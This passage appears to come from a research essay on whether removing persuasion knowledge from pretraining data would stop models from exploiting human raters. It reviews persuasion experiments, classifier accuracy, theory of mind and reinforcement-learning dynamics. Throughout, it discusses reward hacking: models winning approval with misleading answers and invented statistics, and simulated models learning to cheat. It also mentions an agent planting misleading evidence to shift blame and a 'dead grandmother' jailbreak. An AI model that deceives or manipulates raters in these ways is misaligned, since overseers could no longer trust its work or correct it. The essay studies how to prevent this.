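A method that tolerates missing labels would be useful for persuasion, because a classifier would probably miss much of the relevant text. But the reserved part of the model can absorb knowledge from unlabelled text only if the network processes that text like the labelled examples. Spanish text has similar features wherever it appears, but it is less clear that a part trained on textbooks about influence would also absorb what the model learns from a cleverly worded apology.

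A more serious difficulty is that a model needs much of the same knowledge to predict ordinary text, such as product reviews and letters asking for a loan. Selective masking switches off the reserved part for text that developers want to keep, so the rest of the network has to learn that shared knowledge. Deleting the reserved part might remove the names of techniques and the standard scripts for closing a sale, but leave the model's knowledge of its audience intact. If developers labelled reviews and letters as persuasive too, the reserved part would hold more of that knowledge, and deleting it would make the model worse at understanding ordinary arguments.

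The newer unlearning methods have the same limitation, because they spare what the forget set shares with other text. Sondej and colleagues found that the prominent directions in their biology data corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", while the less prominent ones responded to specialised material such as "plasmid-only reverse genetics". This division is useful in biology, where the specialised material is the dangerous part. In persuasion, the shared part may matter most for exploiting raters, because it probably includes the model's ability to predict what a reader will accept.

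Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate an unwanted ability from wanted ones when they overlap heavily. They also don't know whether feedback training would strengthen or erode the separation between their modules and the rest of the network. There seems to be no published attempt to confine persuasion knowledge to part of a model, but a small one would be affordable. Researchers could reserve part of a model for text about influence, delete that part, and then measure how convincingly the model argues and how well it predicts ordinary conversation. If it argued as well as before, or became much worse at both tasks, there would be little reason to try the method on a larger model.

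## Could a filter find the text that teaches persuasion?

Developers would have to know what makes a model persuasive to label text for filtering or unlearning. The largest experiments suggest that persuasiveness depends mainly on the number of factual claims the model makes. Models learn those facts from text on every subject, and a filter for persuasion would leave most of that text in place.

### Facts and technique

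Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for two to ten turns, and then rated it again. The model had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

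Each model received one of eight prompts. The simplest, which only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points. Two prompts that drew on political psychology moved opinion less than the simplest one. One told the model to fit its argument to the listener's values (moral reframing), and the other told it to ask about the listener's experiences and listen before arguing (deep canvassing).

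The researchers also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all conditions in the study, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Giving the model information about the participant, or training it on such information, added only 0.4 points on average, which is evidence against the idea that models persuade mainly by understanding the individual.

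Later training affected persuasiveness more than the amount of computation used in pretraining. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, whereas ten times as much computation in pretraining added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, with no detectable effect on persuasiveness. They then trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to select the best of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points, although the language model could already write all the replies being selected from.

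The persuasive conversations didn't help, but in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, supervised training on persuasive data did make a model more persuasive. The models and data differed, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though they had helped to choose the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points on political issues. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the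 AI by 21.3 pence.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

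These results are stronger evidence that information matters than that technique doesn't. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, so they did not learn how well other methods would have worked. Shorter and slower messages may also have given people more time to think of objections. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI well above the canvassers for helping them plan how to act and for building on small commitments, both established techniques of influence. But they also rated it higher on every other item, so they may have found it more convincing overall.

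Asking a model for facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models either the information prompt from the 2025 study or a plain request to persuade. On average across the models, the two prompts were about equally persuasive. With GPT-4.1, the plain prompt increased the share of participants who took the model's side by 17.1 percentage points, and the information prompt by only 12.7. This doesn't show that the persuasion came from technique, because a model may supply plenty of facts without a special prompt, but it does make the link between information and persuasion less certain.

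If models persuade mainly through facts and clear argument, removing texts about technique would make them only slightly less persuasive. A model that had never read about framing or reciprocity could still give twelve reasons to oppose a tax, which it would have learned from news reports and economics textbooks.

### From political opinion to rating answers

Unlike people discussing immigration, raters usually judge whether an answer is correct or useful, and they may have a source to check it against. Many read a finished answer instead of having a conversation, and in the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The models in those experiments were also told to persuade, whereas feedback training rewards whatever raters approve of, including agreement with them.

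People's difficulty in checking many claims probably does carry over to raters. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A rater with three minutes to check an answer containing twenty specific claims is likely to have the same trouble. This would help explain why invented statistics convinced raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and why raters tend to favour long answers.

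The claims also became less accurate as they became more numerous. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked one version of GPT-4o for information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. But when they told a Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of producing many claims than a technique for persuading people. A model could learn to produce many claims, and make more errors as a result, during feedback training even if its pretraining data contained nothing about deception.

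The comparison with political persuasion seems reasonable for long factual answers, but it has little relevance to the misleading programs or the agreement with users described earlier.

### Where the knowledge is

A filter might still be worth having if persuasive technique adds something to the facts, but it would have to handle many kinds of text. The table roughly outlines them. Explicit sources describe techniques, while implicit sources use them or show how people react.

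| Source | What a model could learn from it | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers and textbooks | Which errors of judgement people make, and under what conditions | Explicit |
| Sales and negotiation guides | How to answer a hesitant buyer, or when to make the first offer | Explicit |
| Forums about manipulation | Scripts for creating guilt or false trust, with reports of what worked | Explicit, with implicit examples |
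| Advertisements and fundraising letters | How to create urgency or sympathy in a few words | Implicit |
| Product reviews | What convinced buyers and what put them off | Mostly implicit |
| Political speeches | How to flatter an audience and discredit an opponent | Implicit |
| Fiction | How characters charm, deceive and see through one another | Mostly implicit |
| Everyday arguments | Which replies win people over and which make them angry | Implicit |

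Many documents belong in both groups. A novel may have a swindler explain the trade to an apprentice, and a product review may mention that the salesman claimed the item was the last one in stock. A consumer advice page that lists the tricks of dishonest builders teaches them explicitly, although its purpose is to protect people.

Implicit persuasion is common in ordinary advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for 40 persuasion techniques in the most popular replies to questions on four Reddit forums, and found at least one in 63.4% of the replies. When they put similar questions to five language models in simulated conversations, 7,654 of the 7,657 responses contained at least one.

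The most common technique in the models' responses was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of them. A filter that counted logical appeal as persuasion would remove almost any explanation that gives reasons. Developers could limit the filter to manipulation, but they would then have to decide whether each appeal to fear exploits a weakness or is a fair warning.

### What people and classifiers can identify

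Researchers have tested classifiers of persuasion technique mainly in shared tasks, competitions where teams label the same texts. The results depend heavily on how detailed the labels must be. Jose and colleagues' classifier for telling propaganda articles from other articles reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. Their classifiers for six common techniques averaged 0.82 when labelling whole sentences. The best system in a 2020 competition on 18 techniques, which worked with individual phrases, scored 0.62.

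A filter doesn't need to name the technique, so the yes-or-no scores are the more relevant ones. They can look better than they are, though. In *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that covered 25 techniques in parliamentary debates and social media posts in five languages. For deciding whether a paragraph contained any technique at all, the best F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the language. But 444 of the 590 Russian paragraphs did contain one. A filter that flagged every Russian paragraph would have had perfect recall and a precision of about 0.75, which gives

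F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.86

The best Russian system scored 0.87. The best Slovene system's score of 0.86 is more impressive, because only about a third of the Slovene paragraphs contained a technique, and flagging every paragraph would have scored 0.49. So classifiers can learn to recognise persuasive paragraphs, at least in political debate. Identifying which techniques a paragraph uses is much harder, and the best scores on that task, averaged over the techniques, ranged from 0.21 to 0.36.

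The results were similar for posts on Telegram, a messaging service. In *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation*, Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi (2025) describe a competition with 9,557 posts labelled by media experts. The best system scored 0.49 for naming the techniques and 0.64 for marking the manipulative words. A developer would need the second ability to remove only the manipulative passages from a document.

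Even trained annotators struggle to identify some persuasion techniques. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, found at least one technique in 46–59% of the sentences they collected, depending on the language. Their annotators had the most trouble with techniques that resemble ordinary reasoning, such as changing the subject or slightly misrepresenting an opponent. To spot a misrepresentation, the reader has to know what the opponent said, which may be several pages back or in another document. A filter that examines passages one at a time would miss many of these cases.

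Better classifiers can't entirely solve this, because people disagree about the right labels. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people give the same label to 80% of texts and would have matched on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. For the strategies in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two human annotators reached a κ of 0.66. GPT-5.1 reached 0.57 with one of them and 0.74 with the other, so on average it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other.

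Agreement is higher when the categories are narrow and concrete. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports agreement of 0.85 to 1.0 for three sales strategies, such as mentioning that a product is popular with other buyers. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) had three language models sort messages from charity fundraising conversations into 41 strategies, and their agreement was only 0.38 to 0.54. It rose to 0.66 to 0.75 when they only had to separate persuasion from managing the conversation. Developers could get fairly consistent labels for a short list of sales tactics, but the list would cover only a small part of what a model might learn about persuasion.

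The closest thing to a working filter for this kind of material is a Microsoft classifier that separates web pages that promote a harm from pages that only discuss it (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safer Pretraining*). For sexual content, its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88. For "ideological harm", which includes misinformation and political radicalisation, its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.57. Most of the pages it wrongly flagged reported harmful acts or statements without endorsing them.

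Mendu and colleagues want to keep pages that discuss a harm, but a persuasion filter would often have to remove them, because an article that analyses a confidence trick may teach more about it than the swindler's own letter. Developers therefore couldn't simply reuse filters for harmful content. Such filters also differ greatly in what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven of them on the same web pages. One list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, while a filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia removed 12.7% and 15.1% respectively. The definition of manipulation would similarly affect whose writing the model learned from.

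These classifiers were built to detect persuasion techniques in a passage, mostly in politics and news, not to find text that makes a model more persuasive. The text that teaches a model most about its readers may contain none of the techniques on any existing list. There seems to be no published measurement of how well a classifier could find that text across the whole web.

### Filtering ten trillion tokens

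A calculation with assumed numbers gives some sense of the scale. Suppose that a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 1% is explicit persuasion knowledge and a further 20% is implicit. Nobody has measured these shares, and both figures are assumptions. For comparison, Mendu and colleagues found that pages promoting any of five kinds of harm made up 2.1–4.1% of three large web collections. The amounts removed and missed are

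tokens removed = corpus × target share × recall / precision

targets missed = corpus × target share × (1 − recall)

The table uses a precision of 44%, which the word list in *Deep Ignorance* achieved on biology. It treats the two kinds of knowledge separately, assuming 95% recall for explicit text and 98% for implicit text.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Target text in the corpus | 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
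| Target text removed | 95 billion | 1.96 trillion |
| Other text removed by mistake | 121 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Total removed | 216 billion | 4.5 trillion |
| Target text left in place | 5 billion | 40 billion |

The explicit filter would remove about 2% of the corpus, a loss a developer could easily accept. The 5 billion tokens it missed would fill about 38,000 books of 130,000 tokens each. That might not matter much by itself, since imperfect filters worked well in medicine. The larger problem is that the filter would leave in the 2 trillion tokens of implicit text, from which the model could learn many of the same things.

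The implicit filter would remove almost half the corpus and still leave the equivalent of about 300,000 books of persuasive writing. The assumption of 44% precision may be too pessimistic here, because it means the filter wrongly removes 31% of the text it should keep, compared with 1.2% in the explicit case. If developers could keep that error rate at 1.2%, the implicit filter would remove about 2.1 trillion tokens instead of 4.5 trillion.

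The competition results give little reason to expect such accuracy for implicit persuasion, where even trained annotators disagree. A better classifier could make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect one would remove 2 trillion tokens, including most of the speeches, advertisements and everyday arguments in the corpus.

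## What would a model lose along with this knowledge?

Knowing how people read and decide can also help a model get the truth across. In the lease example, a writer who expected the rater to stop at clause 14 could have opened Answer B with the line in the annex that suspends that clause, and the rater would probably have chosen correctly. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their model was right more often, but its arguments were often unconvincing. Removing persuasion knowledge could therefore make raters less likely to approve of correct answers as well as wrong ones. It could also make the model worse at many jobs unrelated to ratings.

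### Honest work that uses the same knowledge

| Ability | What it shares with manipulation | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a request | Inferring what the user wants and already believes | The model uses the inference to answer the user, not to steer them |
| Teaching | Finding a misconception and the example that will dislodge it | The pupil ends up better able to check the claim |
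| Counselling | Noticing shame or fear and choosing words that ease it | The counsellor serves the client's goals and hopes to become unnecessary |
| Health communication | Knowing how wording changes the way people judge a risk | The patient hears the risks as well as the benefits |
| Negotiation | Guessing the other side's limit and making a high opening offer | Both sides know that the other wants a good deal |
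| Editing | Predicting where a reader will doubt or lose interest | The editor makes the case clearer without changing the evidence |
| Fiction | Imagining how a liar thinks and why the victim believes the lie | The reader knows that the story is invented |

A filter can remove only what is in the middle column, and removing it would weaken both the honest and the dishonest use. For example, patients tend to think better of an operation when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A doctor who knows this can give both figures, while a clinic that wants to sell operations can give only the first. Honest and dishonest uses are hardest to separate in negotiation, where hiding one's limit is normal but would count as deception almost anywhere else.

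Casper's essay on narrowly scoped models lists human psychology among the subjects that developers might want to keep out of advanced models in high-stakes settings. Removing knowledge of psychology could make sense for a model that designs circuit boards, but a chatbot that tutors children or talks to anxious patients needs that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that an AI without models of humans would be less useful, and this concern applies especially to chatbots.

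A filter for implicit persuasion would probably most harm a model's editing and fiction, since it would remove many of the speeches, advertisements and novels from which the model learns to write well. It could also weaken other abilities. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one kind of source at a time from a large text collection and pretrained a new model on the rest. Removing books, which made up about 7% of the data, lowered average performance on 27 question-answering tests by 2.7%, while removing academic papers, about 13% of the data, did not lower it. The books included non-fiction, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from removing stories.

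### Where models learn what other people believe

Most of the abilities in the table depend on theory of mind, the ability to infer what another person believes, wants or feels. The usual test is a story about a false belief. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. A child who understands that Maxi doesn't know the chocolate was moved will say that he will look in the blue cupboard.

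In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 openly available models 192 versions of such stories. They checked that the stories were not in the training data of the OLMo models, the family they studied most closely. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move, but worse when the character had watched it. The word "thinks" caused much of this pattern. If the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the", models leaned towards the book's original location, whether or not John had seen someone move it. People often write "thinks" when a belief may be wrong, and the models seem to have learned this association during pretraining.

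Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tracked the ability through training. It appeared late in pretraining, and only in models that were large enough and trained on enough text. Models from the older Pythia family, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. Even the best model, with 13 billion parameters, did badly on false beliefs after pretraining unless the story contained a word such as "thinks", though later training helped. The model also made mistakes about the character who had moved the object and must have known where it was.

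These results suggest that theory of mind doesn't come from a small set of documents that a filter could remove. A filter for sales manuals and psychology textbooks would probably leave it almost intact. A filter that removed a fifth or more of the training text might weaken it, because it would take out many of the stories and conversations in which people believe different things. This is only an inference, since neither study varied what the text was about.

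Damage to theory of mind could also make a model worse at understanding requests. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that models' theory of mind scores were connected to their scores on pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Differences in model size and later training did not fully explain the connection.

Newer models can use what others believe to plan as well as to answer questions. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that another was in the kitchen. The models couldn't argue with the characters, so they had to move objects and send people in and out of rooms to control what each character saw. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, although its performance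 varied more than theirs with the setting of the story. Every model, like the human participants, did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. To create a false belief, the planner also has to keep someone from seeing what really happened.

Slater and colleagues point out that an assistant may need this ability to make sure a user notices that a friend's flight is late. The same ability would help an agent shift the blame for its own mistake onto another agent by leaving misleading evidence in view.

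### Persuading people without understanding them

If persuasion depended on theory of mind, removing one would also remove the other. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, and the target doesn't know four of the nine facts about these effects. If it learns two particular facts, it will choose the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will choose another one. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

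In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. The model was o3, which OpenAI released in 2025.

| Target | Persuader | Had to ask | Could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that responds only to relevant facts | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| | People | 29% | 22% |
| A person playing a role with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
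| | People | 34% | 35% |
| A person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to ask what its target knew or valued, it did no better than chance against the program, and people did much better. Against human targets, o3 did at least as well as people, without learning more about them. In the role-playing games where it had to ask, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 0.4 times per game, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders, but it disclosed 4.4 facts per game, compared with their 1.9. This resembles the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which making many claims made models persuasive.

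In the role-playing games, the human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information, and sometimes made a better one, so they were not simply being careless. Moore and colleagues suggest that people volunteered information, or were happy to go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by doing so.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The program never offered information unless the persuader asked for it, so o3 may have failed because it is bad at planning several steps ahead, not because it understands minds poorly. The researchers also had to exclude many of the games with people, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. In the two experiments with human targets, the difference between o3 and people was too small to be statistically reliable when the persuader had to ask for information.

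Still, the result is discouraging for the proposal. A model can persuade people without finding out much about them, so damaging its theory of mind might make it a worse tutor without making it much less persuasive. Developers would want a model that understands people well but is bad at exploiting them, and no published experiment seems to have produced one.

### Changing minds for good reasons

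Some persuasion by AI is beneficial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which addressed their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

*Just the Facts* (2026) repeated the procedure with several variations. Some participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, some debated it openly, and some read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. In the original study, participants had rated an AI's summary of their belief, which often included the evidence they had given. They could therefore have lowered their rating because they no longer trusted that evidence, while still believing in the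 conspiracy. To address this, the new study varied how specific the summary was and when participants rated their belief.

The title of *Just the Facts* suggests that information may account for most of the benefit of these conversations. If so, filtering out texts about persuasion techniques would remove little of that benefit.

### Recognising manipulation

A model may also need knowledge of manipulation to protect people from it. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a message from someone who claims to be her grandson. He says he is in jail, needs money within the hour and doesn't want his parents to know. The message could be true, but a model with knowledge of fraud would flag the urgency and secrecy and suggest calling the grandson on his usual number. A model without that knowledge might help her make the transfer.

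Users can manipulate the model as well. In one old trick, they asked a chatbot to play a dead grandmother who used to read them dangerous instructions as bedtime stories. One reader of Casper's essay warned that a model that knew only harmless things would be like a rabbit, unable to protect itself from predators. The reader reported that GPT-2 XL had learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo, another early model, and attributed this to the harmful text in GPT-2's training data. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

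A model also has to recognise misleading answers when developers use it to check its own work or that of other models. A checker that doesn't know people trust accurate quotations would have less reason to object to the quotation from clause 14.

Nobody seems to have measured these losses for manipulation, but several experiments have measured them for toxic language, such as insults and threats. Longpre and colleagues removed web pages that a classifier scored as toxic, then pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the remaining text. They tested how often the models wrote toxic text and, after training on labelled examples, how well they recognised it.

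The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the web text. The resulting model wrote toxic text about half as often, but its scores for recognising such text fell by 5% on average. On the hardest of the four recognition tests, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A milder filter, which removed 14% of the text, reduced toxic writing by 24% and recognition by 1.6%. Removing the least toxic 8% instead improved recognition by 1.4%, but the model wrote toxic text more often.

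The smaller changes may be noise, because two sets of results for the unfiltered data differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The large drop on the hardest test is probably real. The smaller amount of text can't fully explain it, since a filter for writing quality removed even more text and slightly improved recognition. The loss also remained after training on labelled examples, so developers might not be able to repair a persuasion filter's damage by showing the model some scams afterwards.

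In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic text from harmless text and pushes the activity toward the harmless side while the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' writing on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

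| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Weak steering barely affected either model's predictions of ordinary text, but strong steering made both noticeably worse. Adding more than 10% toxic text reduced the benefit. The researchers think a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it much like unrelated ideas, so developers can't suppress it without damaging those ideas too. They found support for this in a tiny artificial model, where a rare pattern became more distinct from the others as they added examples of it.

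This is evidence against filtering if later training discourages the behaviour, as it did here. But raters who like being flattered or reassured would encourage it. In that case, a clear internal representation of manipulation might help developers find and suppress it, though feedback training might also easily strengthen that representation.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that removing harmful text could make models less safe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text graded for harmfulness, and gave all of them the same safety training. They then trained the models on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, and the model trained on only the safest text complied 43.8%.

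The rate fell to 33.6% when the researchers added milder harmful texts rewritten to explain the dangers. It fell to 25.1% with examples of refusals, and to 20.0% with texts about why the behaviour was wrong. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the safest pages also cover fewer subjects, so part of the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% could come from the model being weaker in general. Complying with a harmful request is also different from failing to recognise one.

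### Keeping the understanding but not the skill

Supporters of filtering could reply that a model needs to recognise manipulation but doesn't need to be good at it. The results of Longpre and colleagues give this some support, because their strictest filter halved toxic writing and reduced the ability to recognise it by only a twentieth. But they measured how often the models wrote toxic text unprompted. A model that seldom does this may still be able to write such text, and feedback training can bring out abilities that a model seldom uses.

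Developers could also put some of the knowledge in the prompt when a model needs it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were able to use biological facts provided this way, so a model that checks messages for fraud could work from a page of warning signs. This should help with common scams, which tend to follow a script. But a user could just as easily put sales techniques in the prompt.

The reply is weakest for the misleading answers that matter in rater exploitation. A model can recognise that Answer A would mislead a hurried rater only if it predicts that the rater will check clause 14 and stop, and that prediction is enough to write Answer A. Even a model that couldn't write a manipulative response on purpose could write a dozen responses and pick the one it judged most likely to work. Hackenburg and colleagues made a model more persuasive in roughly this way, but the reward model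 that chose among its responses had learned from people's reactions. A model that can name a manipulative tactic may judge poorly whether it will succeed.

This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask a filtered and an unfiltered model to identify scams, emotional blackmail and true statements that give a false impression, then instruct both to persuade people and compare the results. The reply would be right if the filtered model persuaded people less but recognised manipulation about as well. Casper's essay suggests a useful further comparison with an ordinary model that is simply told to act as if it lacked the knowledge. If the instruction worked equally well, filtering would not be worthwhile.

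### More like medicine or more like toxicity?

How much a model would lose depends partly on whether manipulation is more like medicine, which is a body of terms and facts, or toxicity, which is a way of using ordinary words. Models could still recognise medical questions after medical text was filtered from their training data, but filtering out toxic text made them worse at recognising toxicity.

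Research on persuasion is more like medicine. A model that had never read about loss aversion couldn't explain it to a student, but it could learn the basics from a short passage in the prompt. Other knowledge of persuasion, including most of what the misleading answers in rater experiments seem to have required, is more like toxicity.

Persuasive and manipulative text is in some ways an even worse candidate for filtering than toxic text. A reader can usually tell from the words alone that a message is insulting, but "only three seats remain" is a trick if it is false and useful information if it is true. Raters also tend to dislike insults, so feedback training discourages them, as a toxicity filter does. But raters often like flattery and confident answers, so feedback training may work against a persuasion filter.

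Most users would therefore lose little if developers removed the textbooks, but the removal would probably have little effect on how often raters approve wrong answers. If developers also removed the ordinary writing in which people persuade each other, the effect might be larger. But a model learns from that same writing how to follow a conversation, write a convincing character and notice when someone is lying to a user.

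## Would feedback training teach the missing knowledge again?

Removing persuasion knowledge would change what a model is likely to write when feedback training begins, but not what raters approve of. If hurried raters still prefer the answer that quotes clause 14, training will reward that answer whenever the model writes it. So the benefit of removal depends on how rare such answers become and how much more reward they receive than other answers.

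### Starting odds and rewards

Developers often add a penalty to feedback training to keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives reply y with probability π₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability π(y), and the reply earns a reward r(y). Training then tries to maximise

average of [r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The average is over the trained model's replies, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, so the expression in brackets must have the same value for every reply. It follows that in the ideal trained model

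π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now suppose that an exploitative reply starts with probability p and earns Δ more than the other replies, which all earn the same. Its odds after training are

final odds = p / (1 − p) × exp(Δ / β)

The table converts these odds into probabilities.

| Starting probability | Δ = 5β | Δ = 10β | Δ = 15β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
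| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |

Making the reply a hundred times rarer reduces its final probability from 60% to 1.5% if its advantage is 5β, but makes almost no difference if its advantage is 15β.

If removal divides a small p by k, an extra advantage of β × ln k cancels the effect. For k = 100, this is about 4.6β. If β is 0.1 and the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, an advantage of 5β is half a point, which means that raters prefer the exploitative reply 62% of the time. Raising that to 72% would cancel the hundredfold reduction.

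This calculation assumes that training finds the ideal model, that the other replies are equally good, and that removal changes p but not Δ. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A filtered model might invent less convincing statistics, which would lower Δ. But if it also became worse at explaining correct answers, those answers would score lower, which would raise Δ. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, β. As β approaches zero, the trained model almost always gives the highest-scoring reply, however rare that reply was at the start, unless its starting probability was zero.

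### Replies that training never tries

Actual training can only reward the replies that the model produces. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motivations as well as behaviour: the reward never evaluates what the model doesn't explore. The chance that a reply with probability p doesn't appear in n tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.01% chance of producing a particular reply on each try, the chance that it never produces that reply in 10,000 tries is about 37%. For a reply with a 0.0001% chance per try, it is about 99%. Removal could therefore prevent some exploitation even when it would be highly rewarded, but this protection weakens as training gets longer. Over a million tries, the chance of never producing the rarer reply also falls to about 37%.

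Once the model has found an exploitative reply, a low starting probability mostly buys time. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how fast a trait spreads with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If each reply either has the trait or lacks it, the equation becomes

change in T = T × (1 − T) × (w₁ − w₀)

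Here T is the share of replies with the trait. One training step multiplies the probability of replies with the trait by w₁ on average, and the probability of the others by w₀. If T is zero, the trait can't spread. If T is small and each step makes the trait 10% more common, it takes about 48 steps to grow from 0.01% of replies to 1%, so reducing its initial share a hundredfold would delay exploitation by about that many steps.

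*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, simulates how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result, and shows a similar delay. The simulated model can fail a task, attempt it honestly or cheat. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and cheating always works. A model that starts out equally likely to cheat and to be honest learns to cheat. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to be honest, but switches to cheating with enough further training.

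Geodesic also simulated training on small random samples of attempts. Some runs learned to cheat from starting points that had seemed safe, because the model happened to cheat early and the reward reinforced it. So a filter that worked in one training run might fail in the next. The simulations don't penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Geodesic also warns that they don't prove language models behave the same way.

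Removal is probably less effective in language models than in these simulations, because rewarding one reply also makes similar replies more likely. A model can therefore reach a rare exploit through more common ones that partly work. Suppose an exploit combines four ingredients, such as a firm tone, a genuine quotation, a precise figure and a missing caveat. If each appears independently in 10% of replies, all four appear together in 0.01%. If removal makes each ingredient a third as common, the combination becomes about 80 times rarer, and the model has about a 99% chance of never producing it in 10,000 tries. But if raters reward each ingredient separately, the model will produce each one about once in every 30 tries and can learn them one by one.

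### What the rewards reveal about raters

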